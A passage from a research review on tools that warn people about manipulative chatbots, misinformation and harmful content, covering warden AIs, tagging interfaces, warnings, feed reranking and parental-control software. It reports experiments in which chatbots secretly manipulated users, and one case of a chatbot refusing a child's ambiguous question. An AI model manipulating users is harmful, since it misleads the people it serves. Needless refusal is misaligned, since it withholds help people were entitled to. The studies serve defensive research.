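Weak wardens did nearly as well as strong ones. Manipulators succeeded 13.5% of the time against a warden no more capable than the simulated person it was protecting, and 10.8% of the time against a warden as capable as the manipulator. In a separate comparison of weaker wardens, Gemma-3-4b was one of the two best at stopping manipulators without obstructing honest AIs. It has about 4 billion parameters and can run on an ordinary laptop, so people could use it as a warden without sending their chats to another company.

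The simulations also suggest two ways to improve the notes. Manipulators' success rate was 23 points lower when the warden could explain its concern than when it could only announce that there was a risk. The warden also sent more than twice as many high-risk notes in manipulative conversations as in honest ones, but medium-risk notes were more common in the honest ones. An app that showed only the high-risk notes might therefore avoid many false alarms, although it would probably miss some manipulation.

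However, the simulated people were poor substitutes for real ones. Each model made much the same decision every time, so no single model predicted human choices well. The models were harder to manipulate than people, and they followed the warden's advice extremely closely when the AI was dishonest. The warden had a similar effect on models and people only in the investment task. Wachowiak and colleagues therefore recommend the simulations for comparing designs, but not for estimating how easily people are manipulated.

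### How common manipulation has to be

A warden prevents some bad decisions in manipulative conversations and causes others in honest ones, so its overall value depends on how common manipulation is. Wachowiak and colleagues do not calculate the break-even point, but it can be worked out from their figures.

Let *m* be the share of conversations that are manipulative. In 100 conversations, the warden prevents 35.0 × *m* bad decisions and causes 8.6 × (1 − *m*). If both kinds of error cost the same, the warden does more good than harm when:

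*m* > 8.6 / (35.0 + 8.6), or about 20%

The simulated figures give 14.8 / (22.3 + 14.8), or about 40%. A customer talking to the chatbot of a company that earns commission might well be above both thresholds, but someone who leaves the warden running while asking for recipes is probably far below them.

The assumption of equal costs is reasonable for the hiring task, where either error can end with the weaker candidate getting the job. It is a bad assumption for file access. A successful manipulator can read and change everything in the person's home directory, while a false alarm means that the person has to upload a file by hand. If a successful manipulation costs *k* times as much as a false alarm that changes a decision, the condition becomes:

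*m* > 8.6 / (35.0 × *k* + 8.6)

If being manipulated is ten times as bad as losing good advice (*k* = 10), the warden is worthwhile once at least about 2.4% of conversations are manipulative. If only 1% are manipulative, *k* has to be about 24. If losing good advice is instead four times as bad as being manipulated, as it might be for a patient who ignores an honest warning about a drug, about half of all conversations would have to be manipulative for the warden to be worthwhile.

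These thresholds depend on the accuracy of the figures used to calculate them. If the true harm to honest advice were 4 points instead of 8.6, the 20% threshold would fall to about 10%. The calculation also leaves out the time people spend reading notes that do not change their decision. The threshold would be higher than average for hiring, where the warden prevented less manipulation and did more harm to honest advice. In the board task, the warden helped with both manipulative and honest advice, so it would be worth using however rare manipulation was.

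### Tags that name the tactic

DISARM, the interface that tags a chatbot's manipulative replies, had an even larger effect. Smith and colleagues had 488 American adults each choose a question they were unsure about and discuss it with a chatbot for seven to ten messages. The chatbot secretly promoted a harmful idea, such as pushing someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. Before and after the chat, participants rated how true a related statement was from 0 to 100.

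After the chatbot's third reply, the 238 participants using DISARM received a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative, followed by a short tutorial on the tags and explanations. The other 250 used an ordinary chat window. On average, those with the ordinary window moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's view, while those with DISARM moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. The 95% confidence interval for the 12-point difference was about 8 to 16 points.

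Participants with DISARM also thought the advice was more biased, and rated their trust in the chatbot's intentions at 3.5 out of 7, compared with 5.0 in the other group. Their intention to follow the advice was also lower, but by a smaller margin. Confidence was unaffected, and both groups finished the chat about 11 points more confident in their answers than they started.

Few participants confronted the chatbot, even with a tag under its messages. About 40% of their replies continued the conversation, and fewer than 5% challenged the chatbot's motives. Participants who went along with the chatbot more often also moved further towards its view. This does not prove that arguing back protects people, because people who are harder to persuade are presumably more likely to argue.

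The 78% is probably much higher than a real product would achieve. DISARM took each tactic from the manipulator's own plan, so its tags were nearly always right. A product working from the text alone would miss some manipulation and tag some innocent replies.

The experiment also lacked conversations with an honest AI. Participants who saw a tag were always right to distrust the chatbot, so any increase in suspicion counted as a success. Tags placed at random might also have reduced the shift in beliefs. If false tags made people discount honest medical advice as heavily, the same interface could do a lot of harm. The warden experiment is smaller but more useful to designers assessing this danger, because half of its conversations were honest.

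Smith and colleagues also worry that a tool like theirs could become a "protective honeypot". Users might take the tags as a sign that it is safe to keep talking to a manipulative chatbot, when leaving would be best. The experiment could not show whether tags help people leave, because participants had to send at least seven messages.

### General and specific warnings

The DISARM experiment also cannot separate the effect of the tags from that of the opening notice. If the notice alone produces most of the effect, users may not need software that reads their conversations.

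*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested such a notice in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. The notice said that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present only one side of an issue. Participants then had at least three exchanges with a chatbot that tried to change their minds. In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 issues, such as the minimum wage or the death penalty, with Grok 4.5.

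The second experiment also tested a more specific warning, which added to the general text a statement that the AI had instructions to persuade participants to agree, or disagree, with a particular position. On a scale of 0 to 100, the general warning reduced the change in attitudes by 3.2 points and the specific one by 3.5. The difference was not statistically significant, but the confidence intervals were wide, so a modest advantage for the specific warning remains possible.

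Combining both experiments, Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings reduced persuasion by 48%, with a confidence interval of 37% to 60%. This figure averages the percentage reductions across topics and styles of argument. When they averaged the reductions in points instead, the result was 2.1 points, which would be about a quarter of the 8.4 points people moved on average without a warning. The two averages weight the experiments differently, so the estimate of about half is best treated as approximate.

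General trust in AI fell by 0.8 points out of 100 with the warnings, a drop that could easily be due to chance. Smith and colleagues found that trust in AI assistants fell in both groups, but they measured it after telling all participants that the chatbot had manipulated them.

The simulated warden conversations give mixed support to the idea that a general warning is enough. Instructing the simulated person in advance to look out for guilt, flattery and false urgency worked about as well as some wardens, but several other wardens did better. Notes with explanations also worked much better than notes that only announced a risk. These results conflict with Orchinik and Rand's, possibly because their specific warning revealed only which side the chatbot was on, while a warden's note can also include what is wrong with an argument and what to do next. Simulated people may also pay more attention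 to such details than real people do.

A general warning is inexpensive, requires no access to private messages and does not rely on detecting manipulation. But it is the same whether or not the chatbot is honest, so it doesn't help users tell the difference. Every chatbot in Orchinik and Rand's experiments was trying to persuade, so their results cannot show the warning's effect on honest information. They point out that conversations with AI can also talk people out of conspiracy theories. If a warning halved that effect too, the loss would offset part of the warning's benefit. They call for research on how to make people more discerning without making them more sceptical of everything.

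### Fact-checks written by a chatbot

A browser could also show a language model's verdict beside each news story. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 2,159 Americans. Everyone saw the same 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants judged whether each headline was accurate, and others said whether they would share it. Within each group, participants saw either no fact-checks, fact-checks by people, fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5, or a button they could click to see ChatGPT's fact-check.

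ChatGPT was good at detecting false headlines. It called 18 of the 20 false headlines false and was unsure about the other two, a recall of 90%. It also called four of the 20 true headlines false, so its precision was 82%. But it called only three of the true headlines true and was unsure about the remaining 13.

DeVerna and colleagues measured discernment, the share of true headlines that people believed minus the share of false ones. Fact-checks by people raised discernment by 18 points, while ChatGPT's lowered it by 4.5 points, a change that could be due to chance. The human fact-checks helped mainly by increasing belief in true headlines, by about 16 points, and ChatGPT rarely confirmed true headlines. A screener that only flags bad items may therefore lose much of the benefit of fact-checking.

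ChatGPT's mistakes did harm. When it wrongly called a true headline false, belief in that headline fell by 13 points. When it was unsure about a false headline, belief rose by 9 points, though this figure comes from only two headlines. Perhaps people expected ChatGPT to object to anything really false. People in the sharing group were also 10 points more willing to share those two headlines, but 11 points more willing to share the three true ones that ChatGPT confirmed.

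When people could choose whether to see a fact-check, their discernment was about the same as with no fact-checks. Participants were 29 points more likely to believe a false headline when they had opened ChatGPT's fact-check, even though it correctly labeled the headline false. They may have chosen to open fact-checks for headlines they already found plausible, so this difference does not show that the fact-checks convinced them.

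ChatGPT 3.5 is now a very old model, and it often had no information about the events in the headlines. Current models can search the web and would be unsure about far fewer true headlines. But their remaining errors may be harder to notice, and people who have learned to trust a fact-checker might follow its occasional wrong verdicts more readily than participants followed ChatGPT's.

### When the absence of a warning looks like approval

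Warnings can also affect how readers judge items without them. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) argue that when readers see warnings on some false headlines, they may reasonably conclude that a headline without one has passed a check. Any false headline that the fact-checkers missed then looks more believable than it would if no headlines had warnings.

In the first experiment, 5,271 people rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines. For some participants, half of the false headlines carried the label "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers", which Facebook was using at the time. On a scale from 0 to 1, the label lowered the perceived accuracy of the false headlines that carried it by 0.032 and raised that of unlabelled headlines by 0.011. Both effects were tiny, but the unwanted rise was about a third as large as the intended drop.

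In the second experiment, researchers asked 1,568 people which headlines they would consider sharing and told them that fact-checkers had examined three-quarters of the headlines. Without any stamps, participants said they would consider sharing 29.8% of the false headlines. When three-quarters of the false headlines had a red "FALSE" stamp, the figure fell to 16.1% for the stamped ones but rose to 36.2% for the unstamped ones.

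The stamps were worthwhile overall, reducing the sharing of false headlines by nearly 9 points on average. But if their effects on stamped and unstamped headlines stayed the same size, stamping less than about 32% of the false headlines would increase total sharing. With fewer stamps, the unwanted effect would probably shrink too, since people who rarely see a stamp have less reason to think that someone has checked the unstamped headlines.

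Pennycook and colleagues also found a remedy. When they stamped "TRUE" on three-quarters of the true headlines, participants could see that a headline without any stamp was unchecked, and they were slightly less willing to share the unstamped headlines than people who saw no stamps.

This remedy suits fact-checkers, who cannot check everything. It would work less well for a screening assistant that reads every message, because the absence of a warning means that the assistant has checked the message and found nothing wrong. Users who trust the assistant might therefore be more likely to believe a scam that it misses. A third label, such as "could not verify the sender", would help with doubtful messages, but not with those the assistant misclassifies with high confidence. The effect of the "unsure" verdicts in DeVerna and colleagues' experiment suggests that designers should test the wording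 of such a label carefully.

### Moving hostile posts down the feed

Some screening software changes what people see without warning them. The best-known test appears in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science* in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. Affective polarization is hostility towards supporters of the other political party. During the 2024 American election campaign, 1,256 users of X installed a browser extension that sent their feed to a server before they saw it. A language model on the server scored each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts expressing at least four of these attitudes counted as hostile and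 made up about 11% of the average feed.

The study lasted ten days, and everyone's feed stayed the same for the first three. After that, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed for some people and added more of them for others, while comparison groups kept their normal feeds. People who had hostile posts moved down their feeds saw about 91% fewer of them than their comparison group.

At the end of the experiment, people who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a thermometer scale from 0 to 100, with a confidence interval of 0.2 to 4.1. Those who saw more hostile posts felt 2.5 degrees colder. The effects were similar for Democrats and Republicans. In short surveys inside the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts also rated their anger 5 points lower and their sadness nearly 4 points lower out of 100, but the effect on emotions had disappeared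 by the final survey. Changing the feed had no significant effect on how much time people spent on X or how often they liked and shared posts.

About three-quarters of the participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, which makes it less likely that they were just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. It also shows that a filter can easily change what people read without their noticing. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University's news site that "we didn't remove anything", because removal might raise concerns about censorship. Anyone who scrolled far enough could still find the hostile posts, but for people who read only the top of the feed, moving a post far down has much the same effect as hiding it.

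The closest thing to a replication is a much larger study, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026). It compared normal feeds with five alternatives among 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X, for up to six months around the same election. The alternatives made changes such as ranking constructive posts higher, adding reliable news or replacing political posts with ones likely to appeal to both parties. On average, they reduced a combined measure of polarization by 0.027 standard deviations, a very small amount. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by 1.5 points out of 100.

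The version most like Piccardi and colleagues' filter moved constructive posts up and insults and outrage down. It reduced polarization by 0.042 standard deviations, and people did not report a significantly worse experience. Moving constructive posts up without moving hostile ones down had no significant effect, but the difference between the two versions could be chance. Adding news reduced polarization about as much as the first version, but people liked their feeds less.

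Across all five versions, participants reported slightly worse experiences, and Stray and colleagues found no improvement in well-being, knowledge of the news or empathy for the other party. Participants spent a little less time on Facebook and Reddit but slightly more on X. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so they still saw their usual feeds on their phones, which probably made the effects smaller.

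*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023) reports an earlier experiment that cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 Facebook users during the 2020 election. Participants saw less uncivil language, but their polarization did not measurably change. That experiment selected posts by who had shared them, whereas Piccardi and colleagues selected them by content. This may explain why the results differed, and it would favour filters based on content. Even so, users who filter out hostile posts should expect a calmer feed and only a small change in how they feel about the other side.

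### Long use, tired users and children

Almost all the evidence on warnings comes from single-session experiments in which manipulation was very common. Half of the conversations in the warden experiment were manipulative, as were all of those in the experiments by Smith and colleagues and by Orchinik and Rand. If manipulation were rare in daily life, most warnings would be wrong, but participants had little chance to learn this. Those in the warden experiment rated their trust in the warden at 3.9 out of 5 on average, but after only four conversations.

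Repeated warnings may also become easier to ignore, even when they are accurate. In the interviews that Smith and colleagues held before their main experiment, people said repeated warnings could become a burden, and they rarely used a panel that listed every tactic. The final version interrupts users only once and makes the rest optional to open. It is unknown whether users would still read the tags after a month. Stray and colleagues' experiment lasted long enough to test this kind of effect, but it changed feeds without showing warnings.

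A better test would give people a warden for several months of ordinary, mostly honest conversations. With the participants' general consent, researchers could occasionally add a manipulative chatbot and see whether people still acted on the warden's notes in the third month. They could then switch the warden off and check whether people had become better or worse at spotting manipulation by themselves.

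We can also learn very little about children from these experiments, because the participants were adults. An adult can weigh the broker's claims against a note that recommends sticking to a calculation, but a nine-year-old may not understand the note. A child might also obey every note as if it came from a teacher, which would make false alarms more harmful, or see a warning as a reason to look. Many children's filters hide the item or report it to a parent instead of showing the child a note, and the effect of a report depends on what the parent does next.

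## Studies with parents and children

After a screening assistant reports on a video, some parents ban it, some ask the child about it, and others watch it too. Researchers call these responses parental mediation, and they were studying it well before language models could screen content.

### What parents already do

Parental mediation has three main forms. In restrictive mediation, parents set rules about content or screen time, or switch on a platform's youth mode. In active mediation, they talk with the child about what they see. In co-using, they choose something suitable and watch it with the child. Of the 11 parents interviewed for *YouthCare*, ten restricted what their children watched, four discussed it with them and two watched with them. Those two had the youngest children, aged eight and nine.

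Researchers also divide mediation in other ways. *Exposure to Sexually Explicit Materials and Feelings after Exposure among Adolescents*, a study of nine European countries, distinguishes only two kinds, restrictive and enabling. *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots* (Driscoll, Vucharatavintara and colleagues, 2026) uses a scheme that treats monitoring as a separate form. This distinction is useful for software that sends reports, because a parent who reads a child's history has not yet forbidden or discussed anything.

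All of these take time. A screening assistant can save parents some of the time they spend checking videos, but it is less clear that it can help them talk to their children.

### How YouthCare handles a disagreement

The children interviewed for YouthCare did not expect much from talking to their parents. A 14-year-old boy said that discussions with his parents "usually end up going their ways". A girl of the same age did not dare to bring up her interests face to face because her parents didn't always understand them.

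YouthCare therefore uses a chatbot as an intermediary between parent and child. Both add it on WeChat, the Chinese messaging app, and it talks to each separately. They can rate topics from −2 to 2, or forward videos they consider suitable or unsuitable, from which the model infers the topics and ratings. Most people in the trial began with videos and then corrected the ratings by hand. Parents found this easier than describing what they wanted, although the software sometimes missed a topic.

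"Games" is a likely subject of dispute, since one parent wanted to limit her son's videos about them. Suppose that a 14-year-old forwards several Minecraft videos and gets a rating of 2 for games. The conversation would then go through four stages:

1. **Initial proposal.** The chatbot shows the boy's ratings to his mother, who changes games to −2.
2. **Self-evaluation.** The chatbot points out the conflict and asks each of them for a reason. He might say that all his friends watch these videos, and she might say that he watches them instead of doing his homework.
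3. **Perspective-taking.** The chatbot passes each person's reason to the other and asks whether they want to change their rating. If neither does, it presents the reasons again, up to a fixed number of times.
4. **Final proposal.** The chatbot compares the two sets of ratings. If they match, they become the family's settings. Otherwise, the conversation returns to the third stage.

If the mother and son agree on a rating of 0, the software scores each later video from −2 to 2 for how strongly it features games and shows that score beside the agreed rating for comparison. It also uses general age standards to suggest a suitable age and list any risks.

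A new Minecraft video would score 2 against a setting of 0, so the chart would presumably show a mismatch. But the setting measures how much the family likes a topic, while the score measures how much of it the video contains. The scale also can't represent the most natural compromise, which is allowing games after homework.

If the two never agree, the existing ratings stand. In this example those would presumably be the son's, because he went first, though his mother could still take away his phone. The paper acknowledges that its design assumes parents and children have equal power, which they do not.

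YouthCare's full title includes the word "censorship", but the version that families tried only gave advice. A user forwarded a video to the chatbot and received advice before deciding whether to watch it. A child could ignore the advice or never forward the video.

Over time, parents receive average scores for each topic and charts of the risks found, but no list of videos, which protects some of the child's privacy. If ten videos in a week averaged 2 for games and the family had agreed on −2, the parent would see a clear mismatch. But an average can hide a single unusual video. If the boy had nine astronomy videos and one Minecraft video checked, his average for games could be −1.6, and the parent would have little reason to ask about the Minecraft video.

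### What ten families could show

Ten parent-child pairs, with children aged 8 to 15, tried YouthCare for 30 to 60 minutes. Five had taken part in the earlier interviews. Researchers demonstrated the tool first and helped anyone who got stuck.

Eight of the ten pairs reached an agreement within the ten minutes allowed. With so few pairs, the 95% confidence interval for this success rate runs from about 44% to 97%. The children usually proposed their settings first and the parents made small changes. This sounds fairer than the discussions that children described having at home, but the parents knew that researchers were observing them.

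On average, parents and children rated every part of YouthCare between 4.4 and 4.7 out of 5. One child preferred negotiating by phone to doing it face to face, and a parent said the process showed clearly what their child liked. However, these families were unusually receptive. The researchers had recruited only people who already worried about online videos and wanted to do something about them, and half of the parents were teachers. The trial is good evidence that such families can use YouthCare and like it. It doesn't show whether YouthCare works better than a rival tool or a ten-minute conversation, because the researchers didn't compare it with either.

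The accuracy ratings need even more caution because they came from the users, who together checked about 89 videos that no expert had independently labelled. Users can recognise an obviously wrong warning, but they can't easily tell when the tool has missed something harmful in a video they haven't watched. A high rating therefore shows that users trust the tool, and that trust can be misplaced. In an audit that compared models with human labels on ordinary TikTok videos, the best model missed nearly half of the harmful ones.

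Users reported false alarms. A 14-year-old said the explanations exaggerated minor risks, and a parent complained that the tool classified "critical examples" as negative content, probably meaning videos that show bad behaviour to criticise it. Some parents became anxious when a video with very little violence set off a prominent alert. A false alarm could lead to a pointless argument at home, even though the software doesn't block anything.

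The paper also warns that parents may come to rely on the tool and pay less attention to what their children watch. An hour was too short to tell whether this would happen or to test the long-term summaries, which looked much like the immediate feedback because there was so little to summarise.

For *SET-PAiREd*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2025) visited 20 families with children aged three to five and let the parents edit questions that a language model had written about picture books. A robot could then ask the child the questions during reading. How much the parents worked on the questions depended on their time and energy, whether they enjoyed editing, and how far they trusted the model. If a tool requires a parent's approval, the parent may therefore check less carefully when busy or tired.

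### What parents want chatbots to tell children

Parents cannot preview a chatbot's reply as they can a video, because the reply does not exist until the child asks for it. Many also don't know that their children use chatbots. Driscoll and colleagues cite a 2024 Common Sense Media survey in which 64% of parents did not know that their teenager had used generative AI. In another of the organisation's surveys, published in 2025, nearly three-quarters of American teenagers had used chatbots as companions.

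Driscoll and colleagues interviewed 24 parents of children aged 6 to 18. They recruited ten in person, on and around a university campus, and the other 14, all in the United States, through the research website Prolific. They showed the parents 12 made-up exchanges, written by a small OpenAI model, that each had one question from a child and one reply. The researchers deliberately picked exchanges that four other parents had found realistic but had disagreed about.

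The child's question often worried parents more than the chatbot's reply. Twenty of the 24 parents feared at some point that the child might have harmful intentions. Thirteen complained that the chatbot had missed what the child really meant. For example, when it refused to tell a child how to open a door without a key, one parent objected that the request could be interpreted in more than one way. The refusal would not have helped a child who was locked out of their own house.

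The table shows how many parents wanted each type of change. Most wanted several.

| Change to the chatbot's replies | Parents (of 24) |
|---|---|
| Correct the child's understanding, for example by explaining the danger | 19 |
| Ask what the child means, or offer emotional support | 17 |
| Send the child to a parent, another trusted person or a helpline | 16 |
| Refuse, or remove part of the reply | 14 |
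| Use words and ideas suited to the child's age | 9 |

A filter that only hides bad replies could satisfy just one of these wishes. The software has to take part in the conversation to ask a child why they want to open the door. Some of the changes also concern replies that most filters would allow. One parent objected to the word "asphyxiation" in a warning about gas stoves, because a child who doesn't know the word may not understand the warning. When another child asked how to get around a school's block on a social platform, the chatbot advised against it but mentioned waiting until the child was home, which some parents saw as undermining the rule.

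Twenty parents wanted alerts about worrying activity in their children's chats, 13 wanted full transcripts and eight wanted summaries. Parents of younger children asked for transcripts more often, while parents of older children tended to prefer alerts. These preferences depended more on the child than on the topic, so an app could reasonably ask about them once, during setup. The changes parents wanted in the replies varied much more from one exchange to the next.

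The interviews help explain what parents want and why, but 24 parents are too few to show how common each wish is, and the examples may have made them more worried than usual. What parents do can also differ from what they say they want. Of the 21 whose children had used a chatbot, ten had never monitored it or changed its settings. The parents also didn't try the alerts in daily life, and some of the 20 parents might well turn them off after a month of mostly false alarms.

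Driscoll and colleagues did not interview children. One parent thought a child might ask a chatbot about starting a fire because the chatbot would not tell anyone. If the child knew about the alerts, they might keep the question to themselves.

### How parents and teenagers would answer a groomer

In *From Vulnerable to Resilient*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 American parents of teenagers and 23 teenagers aged 13 to 17 about replying to unwanted sexual advances online. The parents and teenagers came from different families, so that nobody would have to face a relative after answering. In recruiting the teenagers, the researchers received 392 initial responses but could verify only 23 teenagers who finished the survey.

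The participants read ten short chats adapted from real grooming conversations. The first contained a friendly request for a phone number, and later ones included requests for photos and a meeting. For each chat, participants wrote one reply that they thought would put a teenager in more danger and one that they thought would make them safer, then explained the difference. They wrote 740 replies of each kind. The researchers sorted the replies into the types below, and one reply could belong to several types.

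| Type of reply | Parents | Teenagers |
|---|---|---|
| **Risky replies** | | |
| Keeps the conversation going or deepens it | 44% | 58% |
| Agrees to the request | 36% | 35% |
| Reveals loneliness, hesitation or being alone | 23% | 17% |
| Dismisses the risk or promises secrecy | 16% | 12% |
| **Safer replies** | | |
| Sets a boundary | 72% | 67% |
| Refuses, ends the chat or threatens to report it | 56% | 57% |
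| Shows awareness of the risk or mentions a parent | 37% | 31% |
| Avoids the question | 16% | 17% |

The two generations largely agreed about how to stay safe. The biggest difference was that teenagers' examples of risky replies more often just continued the conversation, such as with a compliment or a flirtatious question. Parents' examples were somewhat more likely to have the teenager admit to feeling lonely or being home alone. The teenagers' replies all came from 23 people, so a few unusual participants could have considerably affected these differences. The researchers tested for differences between stages of grooming but not between generations.

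Safer replies became firmer as the chats became more threatening. When the stranger asked for a phone number, participants often set a friendly boundary, such as staying on the current app. When he asked about sex or a meeting, they more often refused outright. Zhang and colleagues suggest that software could identify the stage of a conversation and recommend a reply to suit it. This approach seems more promising than telling a teenager to block everyone who asks about her family, because she may think she is making a friend and ignore the advice.

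However, nobody tested whether the suggested replies would work. A groomer who hears that your father is at home might give up, or might ask again the next day. The participants also knew from the start that the survey was about unwanted sexual advances, so their answers show how they reason once they suspect something, but not whether they would have become suspicious in a real chat.

Thirteen of the 23 teenagers said they had experienced such advances, but only 14 of the 51 parents said that they or their teenagers had. Zhang and colleagues suggest that parents may underestimate the problem. This is plausible, but the parents and teenagers came from different families. The researchers also recruited the teenagers through flyers, social media and personal contacts, and the parents through a paid research website, so the two groups may have had different experiences.

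### Whether household filters work

Researchers have used much larger surveys to study whether a filter at home changes what teenagers see. Przybylski and Nash, in *Internet Filtering and Adolescent Exposure to Online Sexual Material* (2018), compared families with and without filters in two datasets. The first, from 2010, had usable answers from 13,176 pairs of parents and children aged 11 to 16 in 25 European countries, including Turkey. The second was a new survey of 1,004 pairs of parents and teenagers aged 14 and 15 in Britain. Przybylski and Nash registered their plan for the British analysis before collecting the data, so they couldn't adjust it later to get a more interesting result.

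The parents said whether they used a filter, and the children privately reported whether they had seen sexual material online. The European survey asked about the past year and the British one about the past six months.

| Saw the material online | No filter | Filter |
|---|---|---|
| Europe, any sexual material | 23% | 16% |
| Europe, violent pornography | 3.7% | 2.4% |
| Britain, any sexual material | 39% | 39% |
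| Britain, violent pornography | 7% | 14% |

To judge whether the European difference was worth having, Przybylski and Nash borrowed a measure from medicine. They calculated how many households would need a filter for one more child to avoid seeing the material:

households needed = 1 / (share exposed without a filter − share exposed with one)

Fifteen households would have to use a filter to keep one child from seeing any sexual material. For particular kinds of material, the number ranged from 17 households for nudity to 77 for violent pornography. The researchers had decided that fewer than ten would be a worthwhile effect, so they considered the benefit too small to matter in practice. That threshold is debatable, since some parents would install a free filter for a one-in-15 chance of helping. In Britain, the filters appeared to have no benefit.

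An earlier study by the same researchers, *Internet Filtering Technology and Aversive Online Experiences in Adolescents* (2017), looked at a wider range of bad experiences, such as frightening videos, impersonation and fraud. It used interviews with 515 British teenagers aged 12 to 15 and their parents. Again, filters had no visible protective effect. Przybylski and Nash call this convincing evidence, but only 71 of the teenagers reported any of these experiences, and for some of them the statistics were inconclusive. The study is therefore stronger evidence against a large benefit than against a small one.

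Nearly a quarter of the parents in that study did not know whether they had a filter, perhaps because large British internet providers were switching filters on by default for new customers. When parents have to choose a filter themselves, few seem to do so. *Exploring the Feasibility and Acceptability of Technological Interventions* cites research in Australia, Britain and the United States in which very few parents had used one. These parents doubted that filters worked, expected their children to get round them and worried about the effect on their relationship with their children.

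### Why filtered homes can look worse

In the British figures, the risk of seeing violent pornography was twice as high in families with filters, probably because those families were different to begin with. For example, a mother may install a filter after finding violent pornography on her son's phone. A survey of the family a month later would record both, although the pornography came first.

Worried parents can also hide a real benefit. Imagine 1,000 teenagers, half of whom have a 40% chance of seeing pornography without a filter and half a 10% chance. Suppose that a filter halves these chances, and that 80% of the parents of high-risk teenagers install one but only 20% of the others do. The results would be:

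- With a filter: 400 high-risk teenagers at 20% and 100 low-risk teenagers at 5%, so 85 of 500 see it, or 17%.
- Without a filter: 100 high-risk teenagers at 40% and 400 low-risk teenagers at 10%, so 80 of 500 see it, or 16%.

A survey would conclude that the filter is useless, even though it halves every teenager's risk.

The bias can also make filters look better than they are, and it probably did in the European data. Parents of 11-year-olds used filters about twice as often as parents of 16-year-olds (29% against 15%), while 16-year-olds were nearly five times as likely to have seen sexual material (35% against 7.5%). Homes without filters therefore had older children on average, who would have seen more anyway. If filters had no effect and each age group were the same size, these age differences would produce a gap of about three percentage points, nearly half of the gap in the table.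 Subtracting those three points raises the number of filtered households needed to protect one extra child from 15 to roughly 28.

Researchers could adjust for age, but they can't easily adjust for how worried a parent is or what a child has already looked for. Przybylski and Nash therefore call for randomised trials. An internet provider could, for example, switch the filter on for a random half of its new customers and ask the children about their experiences a year later. The two groups would then have similar shares of worried parents. The trial should also count blocked pages about health and relationships, which neither study could measure.

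The filters in these surveys mostly blocked websites, so the results are weak evidence about a language model that can judge a video or a chat. But even a more accurate filter on the family's broadband would not affect what a teenager watches on a friend's phone.

### What monitoring does to trust

A parent interviewed for YouthCare said that her 12-year-old son deleted his history after watching videos. She could have demanded to see it, but preferred the idea of a summary she could open when she wanted. Another parent sometimes checked his eight-year-old's viewing history, and a few parents recognised that children might find this intrusive.

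Children are much blunter in public reviews of monitoring apps. *Safety vs. Surveillance* (Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) analysed 736 reviews that children aged 8 to 19 had written of 37 parental-control apps on Google's app store. About three-quarters gave one star, the lowest rating. The children complained that the apps were too restrictive, invaded their privacy and damaged their relationship with their parents. The reviews show what goes wrong when children resent an app, but not how most children feel, because angry children have more reason to write reviews.

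Monitoring can also be useful to teenagers. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, one teenager answered a request for revealing photos by saying that their mother checked the phone with an app. About a fifth of the safer replies mentioned that a parent or someone else might know about the chat. A teenager who finds it awkward to refuse can blame a strict parent, even if the parent doesn't use a monitoring app.

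Parents tend to put safety ahead of privacy. Only a few of the parents Driscoll and colleagues interviewed raised privacy as a concern of their own, and some said explicitly that safety should override it. Others planned to monitor their children less as they grew up, so that teenagers could ask a chatbot about sensitive topics in private.

Young people often want measures other than software. Only 22% of young Australians in a 2021 study supported national pornography filters, according to *Exploring the Feasibility and Acceptability of Technological Interventions*. In *Young People's Perspectives on Age Verification for Online Pornography in Australia*, 34 of the 257 people who added written comments asked for better sex education. Only five said parents should be mainly responsible, preferably through age-appropriate conversations.

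Earlier research cited in *Exposure to Sexually Explicit Materials and Feelings after Exposure among Adolescents* links supportive families and good communication with less exposure to sexual material. This evidence has the same weakness as the filter surveys, because teenagers who get on well with their parents may be less interested in pornography for other reasons, or less willing to admit to watching it.

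Driscoll and colleagues propose a compromise in which a child's chats are private by default. If the software detects something worrying, it alerts the parent and suggests a short talk with the child. If the parent is still worried afterward, they can get wider access, but only for a stated purpose, for a limited time, and with the child's knowledge. A false alarm would then lead to an awkward conversation, whereas a parent with permanent access to the transcripts could read months of private messages because of one misunderstood question.

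## Systems in use on phones, in chatbots and in schools

OpenAI and Meta now offer parents something close to the compromise that Driscoll and colleagues propose, in which a child's chats stay private unless the software detects something worrying. Apple and Google screen images, calls and messages on the phone itself, and many American schools pay a company to scan what students write. The companies describe in some detail how these systems work but publish very little about how often the systems are wrong. Most of the evidence on errors comes from testers who pose as teenagers and reporters who obtain school records.

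| System | Technology | What follows a flag | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's Communication Safety | Image classifier | The phone blurs the image and warns the child | On the device |
| Google's Scam Detection | Small language model on newer Pixel phones | The phone warns its owner | On the device |
| ChatGPT's safety notifications | Not specified | A person usually reviews the flag, then OpenAI alerts the parent | Company servers |
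| Meta AI's alerts | A "dedicated AI system" of unspecified type | A person reviews the flag, then Meta alerts the parent | Company servers |
| Gaggle | Machine-learning classifier | A person reviews the flag, then Gaggle alerts the school | Company servers |

The company writes most of the criterion in all five cases. A parent can switch some of these systems on or off but can't tell them, for example, that talk of dieting is serious in their family.

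### Filters that run on the phone

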